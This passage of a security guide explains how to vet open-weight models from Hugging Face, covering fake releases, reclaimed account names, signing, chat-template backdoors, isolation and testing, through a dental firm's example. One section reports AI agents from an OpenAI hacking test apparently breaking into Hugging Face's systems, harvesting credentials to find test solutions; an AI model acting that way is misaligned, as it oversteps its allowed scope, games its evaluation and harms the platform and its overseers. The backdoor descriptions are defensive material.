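These findings are worrying, but they don't show that thousands of projects run malicious models. A model's name in code doesn't prove that anyone loads the model. Many of the flags presumably mark a risky format rather than an attack, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels may be unreliable. A search for common patterns would also miss a project that checks its models in an unusual way.

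It is also hard to say how many of these developers ignored a warning. Some may have chosen the model before Protect AI flagged it, or copied its name from a tutorial without ever visiting its page. Others may have seen the warning, investigated and correctly decided that the file was harmless. The study is better evidence that warnings on Hugging Face often don't affect the code people write than that developers see them and don't care.

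The survey suggests that people find scanning reassuring, but the GitHub search suggests that they use flagged models anyway. One explanation is that believing a "Safe" label takes no effort, while acting on a warning means finding another model and perhaps rewriting code. False alarms also give people a reason to assume that the next warning is wrong.

### The firm's "Safe" label

The developer at the dental software firm opens each scanner's result for the GGUF file. ClamAV and JFrog both show "No issue", and the pickle scanner shows "not a pickle", which is correct. JFrog lists GGUF among the formats it supports, so at least one of the model scanners has probably examined the file. The label is fair evidence that opening the file won't run known malware.

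This was never the firm's biggest risk, because GGUF files hold data and few attacks work just by opening one. The firm plans to connect the model to an agent that can run commands, so the bigger risk is that the agent does something harmful because of the model's output. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners missed all five of the malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found. Those attacks depended on a user or an agent running something after the model had loaded.

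The developer also finds the repository of the person who made the original fine-tune. It contains a pickle file labelled "Unsafe", and the scan report lists `getattr`. This is probably a false alarm, but nobody at the firm can be sure, so the developer leaves the file alone and writes to ask for a safetensors version. The warning is no reason to reject the GGUF copy, which is a different file in a different format. The copy's "Safe" label also doesn't show whether the unknown account made it from this fine-tune.

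## Checking who published a model and what it was made from

A clean scan is no evidence of who made the firm's file. The model's page has several clues, but the publisher writes some of them and other users can inflate the rest. A cryptographic signature would be better evidence, though few models on open platforms seem to have one.

### Signals on a model's page

| Signal | Who controls it | What it establishes |
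|---|---|---|
| Account name | Whoever registered it | The upload came from someone with access to that account |
| Organisation badge | Hugging Face | The platform has confirmed the organisation's identity |
| Age of account | The account holder, who can wait | The account existed by a certain date |
| Downloads | Anyone who requests files | The platform counted that many requests |
| Likes | Anyone with an account | That many accounts clicked a button |
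| Trending rank | Hugging Face, apparently using recent activity | The page is getting attention |
| Stated base model | The publisher | The publisher's own account of the model's origin |

A model's full name on Hugging Face is an account name, a slash and the model's own name. Account names are unique, but any number of accounts can publish models with the same name. Only the account name identifies the publisher, and a hurried reader can easily mistake one plausible account name for another.

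The badge is the strongest of these signals because publishers can't award it to themselves. But many honest publishers are individuals with no organisation to verify, so a missing badge is weak evidence that a publisher is dishonest.

A very new account is a reason for caution, but an older one is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker can register an account and wait. Accounts can also change their names, as the ARTEX agent's account did within hours, so an old account may have had its current name for only a day.

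### A fake OpenAI release

On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release. Its model card copied OpenAI's nearly word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an added instruction to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords.

The page reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. Of its 667 likes, 657 came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns that a program could easily generate. It is unlikely that 98.5% of the real people who liked a model would have such usernames, though some real people do.

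The evidence that the downloads were artificial is less direct. The 244,000 downloads in 18 hours average almost four per second, which a famous company's release might conceivably reach, and nobody has published a breakdown of real and fake downloads. Some were probably real, because fake downloads can push a page to the top of the trending list, where it attracts people who trust the list.

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April containing almost the same malicious script. Several of the repositories had names suggesting they were versions of DeepSeek or Qwen models. The attacker had apparently been on the platform for at least 13 days before HiddenLayer identified the OpenAI imitation.

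A visitor could have avoided the fake by starting from OpenAI's website and following its link to the model, since OpenAI has no reason to link to a fake page. The fake page's link to OpenAI didn't show who had published it, because anyone can add such a link.

### Account names that strangers could claim

Even a model's correct name can lead to the wrong publisher. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a user or organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could take its name. The new owner could then publish a model under the same full name as an earlier one, and programs requesting the old model would fetch the new one.

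If the original owner deletes the account, those programs stop working, and their developers have a chance to notice. The risk is harder to spot when the owner first transfers the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so the programs keep working. If the owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the stranger's files without showing the developers an error.

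Saraf and Balassiano tested whether an attacker could exploit deleted Hugging Face accounts through two cloud services that offered Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned account names, uploaded models that connected back to their own servers, and gained access to the environments where the services ran them. The Vertex AI environment was an isolated container with limited reach. The researchers removed the code after the demonstration and reported no criminal use of the method.

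Vertex AI put a green check mark beside models that Google had verified would run on the service, including some whose authors no longer existed. The mark was accurate, but a customer could easily have taken it as a judgement about the publisher.

Beyond the two services, Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that used model names a stranger could claim, and Kaggle offered several such models. They reported the issue to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models with missing authors and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano said in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained, although Hugging Face may have changed its rules since. Specifying a model's exact version by its hash protects developers against this kind of switch.

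### Thirty-one imitations of Qwen2

In October 2026, the security company Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 models. Seven accounts published them in two waves starting in September, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. The attacker wanted to mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers. The malicious code ran only if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`.

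People who download a tiny test model usually just want to check that their software works, so they may be less careful about who published it. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog didn't detect the threat. A page unconnected to Alibaba could therefore have shown both the name "Qwen2" and a clean scan.

Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts after receiving complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but a copy from a different account was still available. Removing an account takes away the reputation it has built up, but an attacker who relies on someone else's reputation loses little.

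### How far download counts can be trusted

The most popular Qwen2 imitation had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of just over 32,000 for the whole campaign. It contained no model, so a download counted by Hugging Face evidently doesn't mean that anyone downloaded weights, let alone used them.

Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. Some of the money may have gone elsewhere, but because the sum is so small, most downloads probably didn't lead to sustained mining. Many may have come from automated systems, users who hadn't allowed the code to run, or the attacker.

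Fake approval is a problem on other sites too. Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*, reports that a campaign of fake game cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face used hundreds of thousands of stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, as part of the deception.

A large download count is still some evidence of safety if it built up slowly and if independent projects and papers discuss the model. Steady use over many months gives people time to notice problems, and an attacker would have to keep up the traffic and keep the page online for that long. Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in the unscanned files they inspected from popular repositories. A few thousand downloads on an unknown account are almost no evidence of safety, because attackers have repeatedly reached that level.

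### How signing works

Signing lets a user check a model's origin without relying on popularity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for it, which covers all the files in a model's folder. The process has four steps:

1. Fingerprint: the publisher's software runs each file through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code. Changing even one weight produces a different code.
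2. Signature: the software combines the codes and signs them with the publisher's private key, a secret number. Nobody can feasibly produce the same signature without that key.
3. Verification: the user's software calculates the codes again from the downloaded files. It then uses the publisher's public key, which anyone may have, to check that they match the codes the publisher signed.
4. Identity: the user confirms that the key belongs to the organisation they have in mind.

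*Sentry* (2025) describes the first two steps in Sigstore, a widely used set of signing tools. Sigstore signs the short code rather than the whole model, which saves a lot of work when a model is many gigabytes. It then packages the signature with the material needed to check it.

The mathematics in the first three steps is very reliable, so mistakes are more likely in the fourth. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that the OpenSSF format allows several ways to link a key to an organisation. A publisher can post its public key, but users then have to make sure they got the right one. It can also use a certificate, in which an authority users already trust vouches for the key. Or it can use Sigstore's "keyless" method, in which the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address, and receives a certificate valid for only a few minutes.

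In every case, the user has to know which identity to expect. The people behind the fake OpenAI release could have signed it with their own key and the signature would have been valid, so a program that accepts any valid signature offers no protection against impostors. Requiring OpenAI's signature would have exposed the fake, and requiring the original owner's signature would stop a stranger who had claimed an abandoned account name.

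### How widely publishers sign models

NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in NGC, its catalogue. But customers have to set up the checking themselves, since verification on download "remains manual", according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Red Hat, a business software company, distributes a tool that can check a model's signature automatically before the model starts. The tool is designed for organisations that run models on clusters of servers, so it would be little use to a dental software firm with one workstation.

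Signing seems to be much rarer on open platforms. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers there rarely sign a complete release and tend to treat templates and settings as editable later. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face.

As long as most honest publishers don't sign their models, a missing signature gives a visitor to a fake page no reason for suspicion, and software can't reject unsigned models without rejecting nearly everything. Signing would protect people much more if the best-known publishers all did it and said so on their own websites.

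### What a signature leaves open

A signed model can still be harmful. When the publisher is the attacker, signing helps mainly by making it harder for them to deny responsibility, provided the key can be traced to a real person or company.

A signature also covers only the files that the publisher included. If it covers the weights but not a separate chat template, someone could change the template without invalidating the signature. This is less of a problem with GGUF, where a signature on the file normally covers both.

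A signed model needs a new signature after any modification. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning changes some of a model's weights, so the model has to be signed again. Quantizing also requires a new signature. The base model's maker can't vouch for these changes, so whoever made them has to sign the new version. A fine-tuner's signature is no evidence about the training data, and it would be just as valid if they had trained the model on thousands of poisoned examples.

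A provenance record can fill part of this gap by stating what went into a model and how it was made. Its author can sign it. For example, a record for a fine-tune could list the software used and the hashes of the base model and training files. Whoever made a quantized copy could add a record with the fine-tune's hash, so that a user could trace the copy back to the base model. CycloneDX, a published standard for listing software components, has a version for models and their datasets.

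The chain is only as reliable as its least reliable record. If the fine-tuner leaves out a dataset, the hashes of the others will still match. A record from an independent service that ran the training would be more convincing than the publisher's own, but few hobbyists train models that way. Even with an honest and complete record of which data the publisher used, someone would still have to examine the data for problems.

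### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Most of these checks rely on Hugging Face to deliver the files the publisher uploaded. In July 2026, an intruder got into the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes datasets, and the intruder used that access to collect credentials and reach several internal clusters. AI agents carried out the whole intrusion. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

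The agents had started in an OpenAI test of hacking ability and apparently broke into Hugging Face to find solutions to the test, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a summary of both companies' statements. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July.

Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". Its later technical report seems to support this. According to a summary of the report by the security company Elastic, the only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets related to the test, and there was no evidence of tampering with other public models.

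The agents obtained permission to change a small number of Hugging Face's source-code repositories. The company found no unauthorised change that had reached its released software, which is good news, but the finding depends on what the investigators were able to examine. As *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out, it also doesn't mean the agents were unable to make changes.

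An intruder with enough access to a platform could replace a model and change its displayed hash to match, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the replacement. But the intruder couldn't produce a valid signature from the original publisher unless the publisher also kept its private key on the platform. The intruder could delete the signature, but users who expected one would notice.

The public models appear to have been untouched in July, so nothing suggests that a signature would have prevented any harm. But users of signed models could have confirmed within minutes that those models were unchanged. Everyone else had to wait for Hugging Face to investigate and then trust its findings.

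### Checking the stated base model

The publisher fills in the name of the base model, and may be wrong or lying. Looking at the files was enough to expose the ARTEX agent's supposed Llama model and the most popular Qwen2 imitation. Checking the named base model takes more work when the page does contain a working model.

Comparing weights can settle some of these cases. If an uploader claims that a model is an unmodified copy, its weight files should have the same hashes as the original's. If the upload is an adapter, the user can get the base model from its maker and check it separately.

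A fine-tuned model's weights won't exactly match those of its base model, but they usually stay close. Two models trained from scratch start from different random numbers, so their weights have little in common even if the models have the same design and similar abilities. If billions of weights in two models nearly match, one model almost certainly came from the other, or both came from a common ancestor. Comparing weights doesn't show which model came first or what data the fine-tuner used. A poor match is harder to interpret, because long further training or merging with another model can hide a real relationship.

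The weights in a quantized copy should differ from the originals by no more than the conversion would cause. Suppose a 4-bit format stores a group of weights using 16 evenly spaced values from −0.8 to 0.7. The values are 0.1 apart, so rounding to the nearest one changes a weight by at most 0.05 and can't explain a difference of 0.3. Actual formats are more complicated, and some methods move certain weights further to preserve the model's overall accuracy. It is often simpler to repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and check whether it produces the same file.

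Even a perfect match would not show how the model behaves. A fine-tuner can add a backdoor with small changes to the weights, and the quantization attack by Egashira and colleagues works even if the person who makes the quantized copy is honest.

### The firm's unknown publisher

The developer at the dental software firm starts with the account that published the GGUF copy. The account has no badge, its uploads go back seven weeks, and it has published 30 other quantized copies of various models. It looks like the account of a hobbyist who converts models for other people, but a patient attacker's account might look the same, and the 4,000 downloads don't help the developer decide which it is.

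The base model is easier to trace. The developer goes to the website of the company named on the card and follows its link to an official Hugging Face account, where the base model is listed. This confirms who made the base model, but not that the firm's file came from it. The fine-tuner's page names the same base model and doesn't mention the GGUF copy. Neither the fine-tuner nor the unknown account has signed anything.

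Comparing the GGUF copy with the fine-tune would help, but the fine-tuner has published the weights only as the pickle file that the developer decided not to open. If the fine-tuner sends a safetensors version, the firm can make its own quantized copy and won't need the one from the unknown account, though it would still have to trust the fine-tuner. The fine-tuner has not replied yet, so the developer treats the origin of the GGUF file as unconfirmed and keeps the file off the machine that holds client code.

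## Checking the files and the version that will run

A downloader who can't confirm where a model came from can still limit what its files can do. The five steps are listing every file, choosing a format that holds only data, refusing custom code that nobody has read, loading the model in isolation, and fixing the exact version. The first and last take a few minutes each. Reading custom code takes longer and requires a programmer.

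### Listing every file

Hugging Face shows a repository's files on one page, along with the hash of the latest commit. The user should copy the hash before checking the files, because their findings will apply only to that version.

A language model's repository usually contains the weights, a settings file that describes the model's structure, files for the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model reads), a chat template and the model card. Python files and any file whose purpose isn't obvious need a closer look. The fake OpenAI release included instructions to run a script, which is unusual enough to be a reason to stop.

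Listing the files makes the user less likely to run something they overlooked, but it doesn't show what the files contain. The list for a GGUF model can look reassuringly short because the format packs the settings, tokenizer and template into the same file as the weights.

Many repositories offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors formats. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that popular repositories of this kind had 1.7 billion downloads a month. Hugging Face's Transformers library loads the safetensors version if there is one (Hugging Face, *Loading models*). Other programs may not, so it is safer to download only the file that will be used.

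### What each format can carry

| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions that run on opening | Yes | No | No |
| Tokenizer and settings | Usually in separate files | In separate files | In the same file |
| Chat template | Usually in a separate file | In a separate file | In the same file |
| Main risk on opening | Hostile code | A flaw in the program that reads the file | A flaw in the program that reads the file |

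Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format on the site, but a new default doesn't convert older uploads.

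If a model comes only as a pickle, the user can ask the publisher for a safetensors version or convert the file. Converting can be risky because the converter normally has to open the pickle first. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an early audit of the safetensors library, found that the tool for converting PyTorch files could run arbitrary code. The user should therefore run the converter in isolation.

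Choosing safetensors or GGUF removes the risk of a file that runs code by design, but the program that reads the file can still have flaws, as llama.cpp did this year. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes one that could have let a specially made GGUF file run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes another that remained because an earlier fix was incomplete. The developers have fixed both.

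Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that the security company Cyera has since found ten flaws in llama.cpp, five of which were still unpatched in June. Two of the most serious affected llama.cpp's server program, so they matter most to people who let others connect to their model. Ollama and a similar program, LM Studio, are built on llama.cpp, so they need updating too.

Some data formats can also describe much more than numbers. Digregorio and colleagues found flaws in Keras and Skops, which both store a model's structure as JSON, a plain text format for data. The JSON named the functions that the loading software should use, and the software didn't check those names strictly enough. The researchers concluded that a data format alone guarantees nothing, so users should look at what the format can express and how software processes it.

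A file format, however safe, doesn't affect how a model behaves. A backdoor learned in training consists of ordinary weights, so a safe format stores it along with the rest.

### Checking settings and templates

Settings and templates need a separate check because they can change a model's responses even when the weights stay the same. For example, a settings file can control how random each answer is, and a template can add hidden instructions, as in the timdedid models.

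*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed with 18 models that a changed template could make a model answer wrongly when a certain phrase appeared. Hugging Face's scanners didn't detect the altered files. A template is a short program that a developer can read, but a small addition is easy to miss in a longer one. It is easier to compare the template line by line with the one that the base model's maker publishes.

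This comparison should usually work. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, or one for about every 575 files. A copy that hasn't been tampered with will therefore often have the same template as many others. A difference doesn't prove tampering, since people also edit templates to fix mistakes. A user who can't explain a difference can give llama.cpp another template to use instead of the one in the file. This avoids a tampered template but doesn't fix any problem in the weights.

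### Lists of forbidden and permitted operations

Sometimes a model is available only as a pickle file. Software can then limit what the file does when opened, either by blocking listed operations or by allowing only listed ones.

A list of forbidden functions, like the one in Hugging Face's pickle scanner, works only if it includes every dangerous function in every Python library that might be on the user's machine. A list of permitted functions blocks everything not on it. It usually stops new kinds of attack, but also harmless models that use an unusual function.

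The scanner Fickling has a list of permitted imports. To make it, Trail of Bits researchers examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories, found that most used the same few imports, and approved the harmless ones (*Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*). In a 2025 test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones.

Trail of Bits made the malicious files by adding attacks to clean ones. A list of permitted functions will catch any such attack that needs an unapproved function, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the list works as intended. It is weaker evidence that the list would stop an attacker who has studied it and looks for a way to misuse what it allows. Trail of Bits did review the approved imports by hand with this danger in mind.

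Trail of Bits' 99% figure is also hard to reconcile with the comparison by Qin and colleagues, in which Fickling wrongly flagged 99.5% of harmless files. They may have used a different Fickling check, and their harmless files were less typical. The 99% figure is probably a fair guide for common models, but the list is likely to block unusual ones.

PyTorch has used a permitted list by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues tested the list on 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a file that it would block. When the list blocks a harmless model, people tend to turn the protection off. The developers of Flair, a library for analysing text, did so in their own loading code because their models wouldn't load otherwise.

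Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, reduces this problem by using each machine-learning library's source code to build a separate permitted list for that library. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones, some of which were real attacks. To get past it, an attacker would have to misuse functions that the library itself needs.

That has already happened with Keras. Its developers responded to one flaw by permitting little except Keras's own modules, and Digregorio and colleagues then found functions inside Keras that an attacker could misuse. The developers tightened the checks and added a forbidden list for some of those functions. Even so, a permitted list is the better choice for a file the user has to open, because when it fails, it usually blocks something harmless.

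### Custom code on five platforms

In the study published in January 2026, Siddiq and colleagues looked for custom loading code in almost 2.4 million repositories on five platforms. They then ran several programs, including Bandit and Semgrep, that search code for weaknesses. The last two columns below give the share of repositories with custom code in which each program found at least one problem.

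| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Bandit | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | 31.9% | 4.5% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | 46.2% | 38.5% |

Bandit's and Semgrep's results differ so much for OpenCSG and ModelScope that neither column can be a measure of danger. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were about `assert`, a common Python command that is rarely a security problem. Semgrep's findings are more worrying, because the most common weakness it found on Hugging Face was code that opens untrusted data unsafely, often with pickle. A repository could therefore offer its weights as safetensors and still include code that opens a pickle.

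The researchers also searched for known signs of malware. On Hugging Face, 2,562 repositories produced a match, but 83% of the matches were for a file format used in 3D design, and the researchers found no clear evidence of hidden malware. Their data is from autumn 2025, about a year before the Qwen2 imitations used custom code to mine cryptocurrency.

A platform's scan label is little help in judging custom code. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two other scanners on the same repositories, and none reported anything in the code that could run when a model is loaded. These scanners mainly examine model files. None of the five platforms fully isolates custom code when a user loads a model.

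The simplest policy is to leave `trust_remote_code` off and choose a model that standard software supports. This excludes some good models, at least for a while. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open-weight models of 2025, came with custom code. If the firm or person needs such a model, someone should read every Python file that could run when the model loads, including any code that downloads more files. A reviewer can catch obvious attacks this way but may miss a well-disguised one.

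### When refusing code was not enough

The setting that refuses custom code can fail. In July 2026, the security company Zafran published details of three serious flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, which has roughly seven million downloads a month. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that the flaws let a model repository run code on a user's machine.

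*Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), the official notice for one of the flaws, states that code could run even if the user had refused it or had left the setting at its default, which is to refuse. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, so people who update regularly were safe before the details came out.

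The Transformers library had a milder problem. In September, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, announced that some versions saved a repository's code to the user's disk before asking for consent. The code didn't run unless the user agreed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw 7.8 out of 10 for severity and Hugging Face rated it 4.3. Hugging Face has the better argument, because CISA's score is based on the assumption that an attacker can take over the machine. Version 5.17.0 fixes the flaw.

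Refusing to run custom code still removes most of the risk from it. The user also has to keep the loading software up to date and have a plan in case the refusal doesn't work.

### Loading the model in isolation

llama.cpp's *Security Policy* tells users always to run untrusted models in an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container is lighter because it shares the core of the host's operating system, but a flaw in that core could let a program out.

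The isolated environment should have no internet connection and no passwords, access keys or private files. The user has to set it up independently of the model, because an attacker could have altered any protection that came with the download. Isolation is the most general of the five steps, since it limits the damage from attacks and flaws that nobody knows about yet. Without internet access, an agent also could not have followed the timdedid models' hidden instruction to download a script.

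Isolation can't protect people from weaknesses in output they use elsewhere, such as code a developer copies from the model into a product. An assistant that edits files also needs access to some of them, and each permission weakens the isolation. A separate machine is therefore most useful for a trial period, before the model gets access to anything important.

### Fixing the exact version

These checks cover only the files as they were on the day of the check. The two Mir2k models became more dangerous four days after upload, when their publisher rewrote the templates.

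Most changes are harmless. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) found that changes mostly affected documentation, but some affected the model's structure or how software prepares its input. Version names don't reliably show which kind of change a publisher made. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) compared successive versions of models and found that the weight files differed in 67% of cases where the name suggested a major change and 48% where it suggested a minor one.

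Users can avoid unexpected changes by giving the commit's hash when downloading. The software then fetches that version or reports an error. Hugging Face recommends this particularly for models with custom code. Siddiq and colleagues found that some developers believe choosing a version also gives permission to run code, or that giving permission also chooses a version.

A label such as "main" or "v2.0.0" is less reliable than a hash because the publisher can move it to different files. Bandit's rule B615, which flags downloads without a fixed version, treats such labels as unsafe. Siddiq and colleagues scanned custom code on Hugging Face with Bandit and found 3,803 violations of this rule. Even if a user fixes the version of one of these models, its code may still download new files from another source each time it runs.

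*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) is a good example of the record-keeping needed for repeatable results. It lists the repository, commit and download date for each of its 15 GGUF models. Twelve came from Unsloth, which publishes converted copies of other developers' models, so the original models' names wouldn't have been enough to identify the files. The list gives only the first seven characters of each commit's hash. Recording all 40 is safer because different commits can start with the same seven.

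Fixing the version prevents unannounced changes, but it also preserves any problems the files had when they were downloaded, and the user won't get the publisher's corrections automatically. The llama.cpp policy recommends comparing a file's hash with a known good value, but there may be none for an unknown publisher's files. A hash recorded by the user only shows whether the file has changed since then. The user should also keep a copy of the files, because the publisher can delete the repository.

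### Testing the copy that will run

Fogel and colleagues note that model makers usually release full-precision weights and leave others to make GGUF copies, so a test report on the maker's page is normally about the original model.

A quantized copy can behave differently from the original that was tested. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) adds that the hardware and the software version can also affect a model's responses. Tests should therefore use the copy that will run, with the same template, settings and software. If any of these changes, the earlier results become less reliable, and a new weight file needs a new test.

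This rule can be expensive for a company that updates its models every week. A small firm can keep one version for months and repeat its tests only when it has a reason to update.

### The firm's five steps

The GGUF repository that the dental software firm found contains three files of different sizes and a model card. It has no Python code that the developer would need to refuse to run. The developer downloads only the file that fits the firm's workstation and records its hash and the full commit hash.

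The template differs from the base model's official one in four lines. Those lines seem to change how the model calls tools, which would be a normal edit for a coding assistant, but the developer isn't sure what one of them does. According to the fine-tuner's page, the model uses the official template, so the developer sets llama.cpp to use that one.

The firm has an old desktop computer that holds no client code. The developer wipes it, installs the latest version of llama.cpp, copies the model over and disconnects the machine from the network. The model loads and writes a passable function for sorting appointments, though it takes almost a minute.

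Eight days later the page shows a new commit with the message "fix". The developer leaves the old version in place.

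## Testing how a model behaves

Once a model is running on an isolated machine, its user can test whether it performs as its model card claims, refuses the requests it should, and behaves differently from its base model. These tests catch many ordinary faults, but they are much less likely to catch backdoors, which stay inactive until their trigger appears.

### What cards report about safety

Many model cards make no safety claim specific enough to test. Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found safety-specific content for 75.2% of them (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). Much of it was general disclaimers that did not describe how anyone had tested the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) similarly found that about 65 of 100 cards addressed safety evaluation, often superficially.

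The figures are much lower for less popular models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and found information on safety risks for 9.8% of them and on limitations for 16.7%. These are probably undercounts, because the software that extracted the information found no model with a stated intended use, although Hugging Face asks publishers for one.

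*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small base models. Only 147 of their model cards (5.5%) documented any safety aim or measure, and in some of those the "measure" was removing the model's refusals. The dental software firm's file is more like these models than like the top 500.

### Whether outsiders can repeat the results

A reported score is more useful if someone else can run the same test. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). In 96.5% of cases, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The most common gaps were the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Some original reports may have included settings that the collected records left out.

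Ghosh and colleagues did not rerun the tests, so the 96.5% figure isn't a failure rate. A tester can often guess a missing setting and get a similar score. But in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. For 98.2% of pairings of a model and a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare.

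Technical reports from model developers have the same weakness. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports, so a difference in scores might come from how the models were tested.

### A workable order of tests

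The cheapest tests should come first, since a model that fails them needs no further work:

1. Run the model on 50 to 100 tasks from the user's own work and check the answers.
2. Repeat one result from the card, with the publisher's settings if the card gives them.
3. Make some harmful requests, and some harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer.
4. Give the base model the same prompts, with the same settings and at the same precision.
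5. Ask about subjects on which the publisher might have an interest or a political reason to mislead.
6. Repeat some of the tests with a different date, user, language or temperature.
7. If the model will act as an agent, give it tools in an isolated environment and record everything it does.

The third step needs both harmful and harmless requests because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) combines refusal rates from seven benchmarks but reports refusals of harmless requests separately, so that they can't raise the main score.

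Many testers have another language model grade the answers, which saves time but adds a source of error. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), automatic safety verdicts are unreliable when a fine-tuned model gives incoherent answers. Someone should read a sample of the answers, especially if the model has become both safer and less competent.

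### How fine-tunes differ from their base models

The comparison in step four matters because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Seth and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this effect in several families of open-weight models. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, and found unpredictable changes in safety.

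Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. Among the medical models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

Han and Takahashi tested seven public models derived from the instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B. On average, they scored 3.1 points lower than the original on resisting harmful requests, but individual scores ranged from 14.2 points lower to 6.2 points higher. The model with the largest drop was trained on a content-safety dataset, and its card mentioned content safety. A model whose publisher had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, perhaps because the researchers gave every model an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. A user who runs that model without the instruction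 might get a very different result.

The researchers also tested four models from the Qwen3 family. On average, these were no worse at resisting harmful requests, but they refused harmless ones more often. A tester who tried only harmful requests would have missed this change.

A base model's test results are therefore a poor guide to the safety of a fine-tune. Chae and colleagues propose a standard card on which publishers would report how a fine-tune's results compare with its base model's. Until such cards are common, a user can make a rough comparison by running a few hundred prompts on both models.

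### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.003, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

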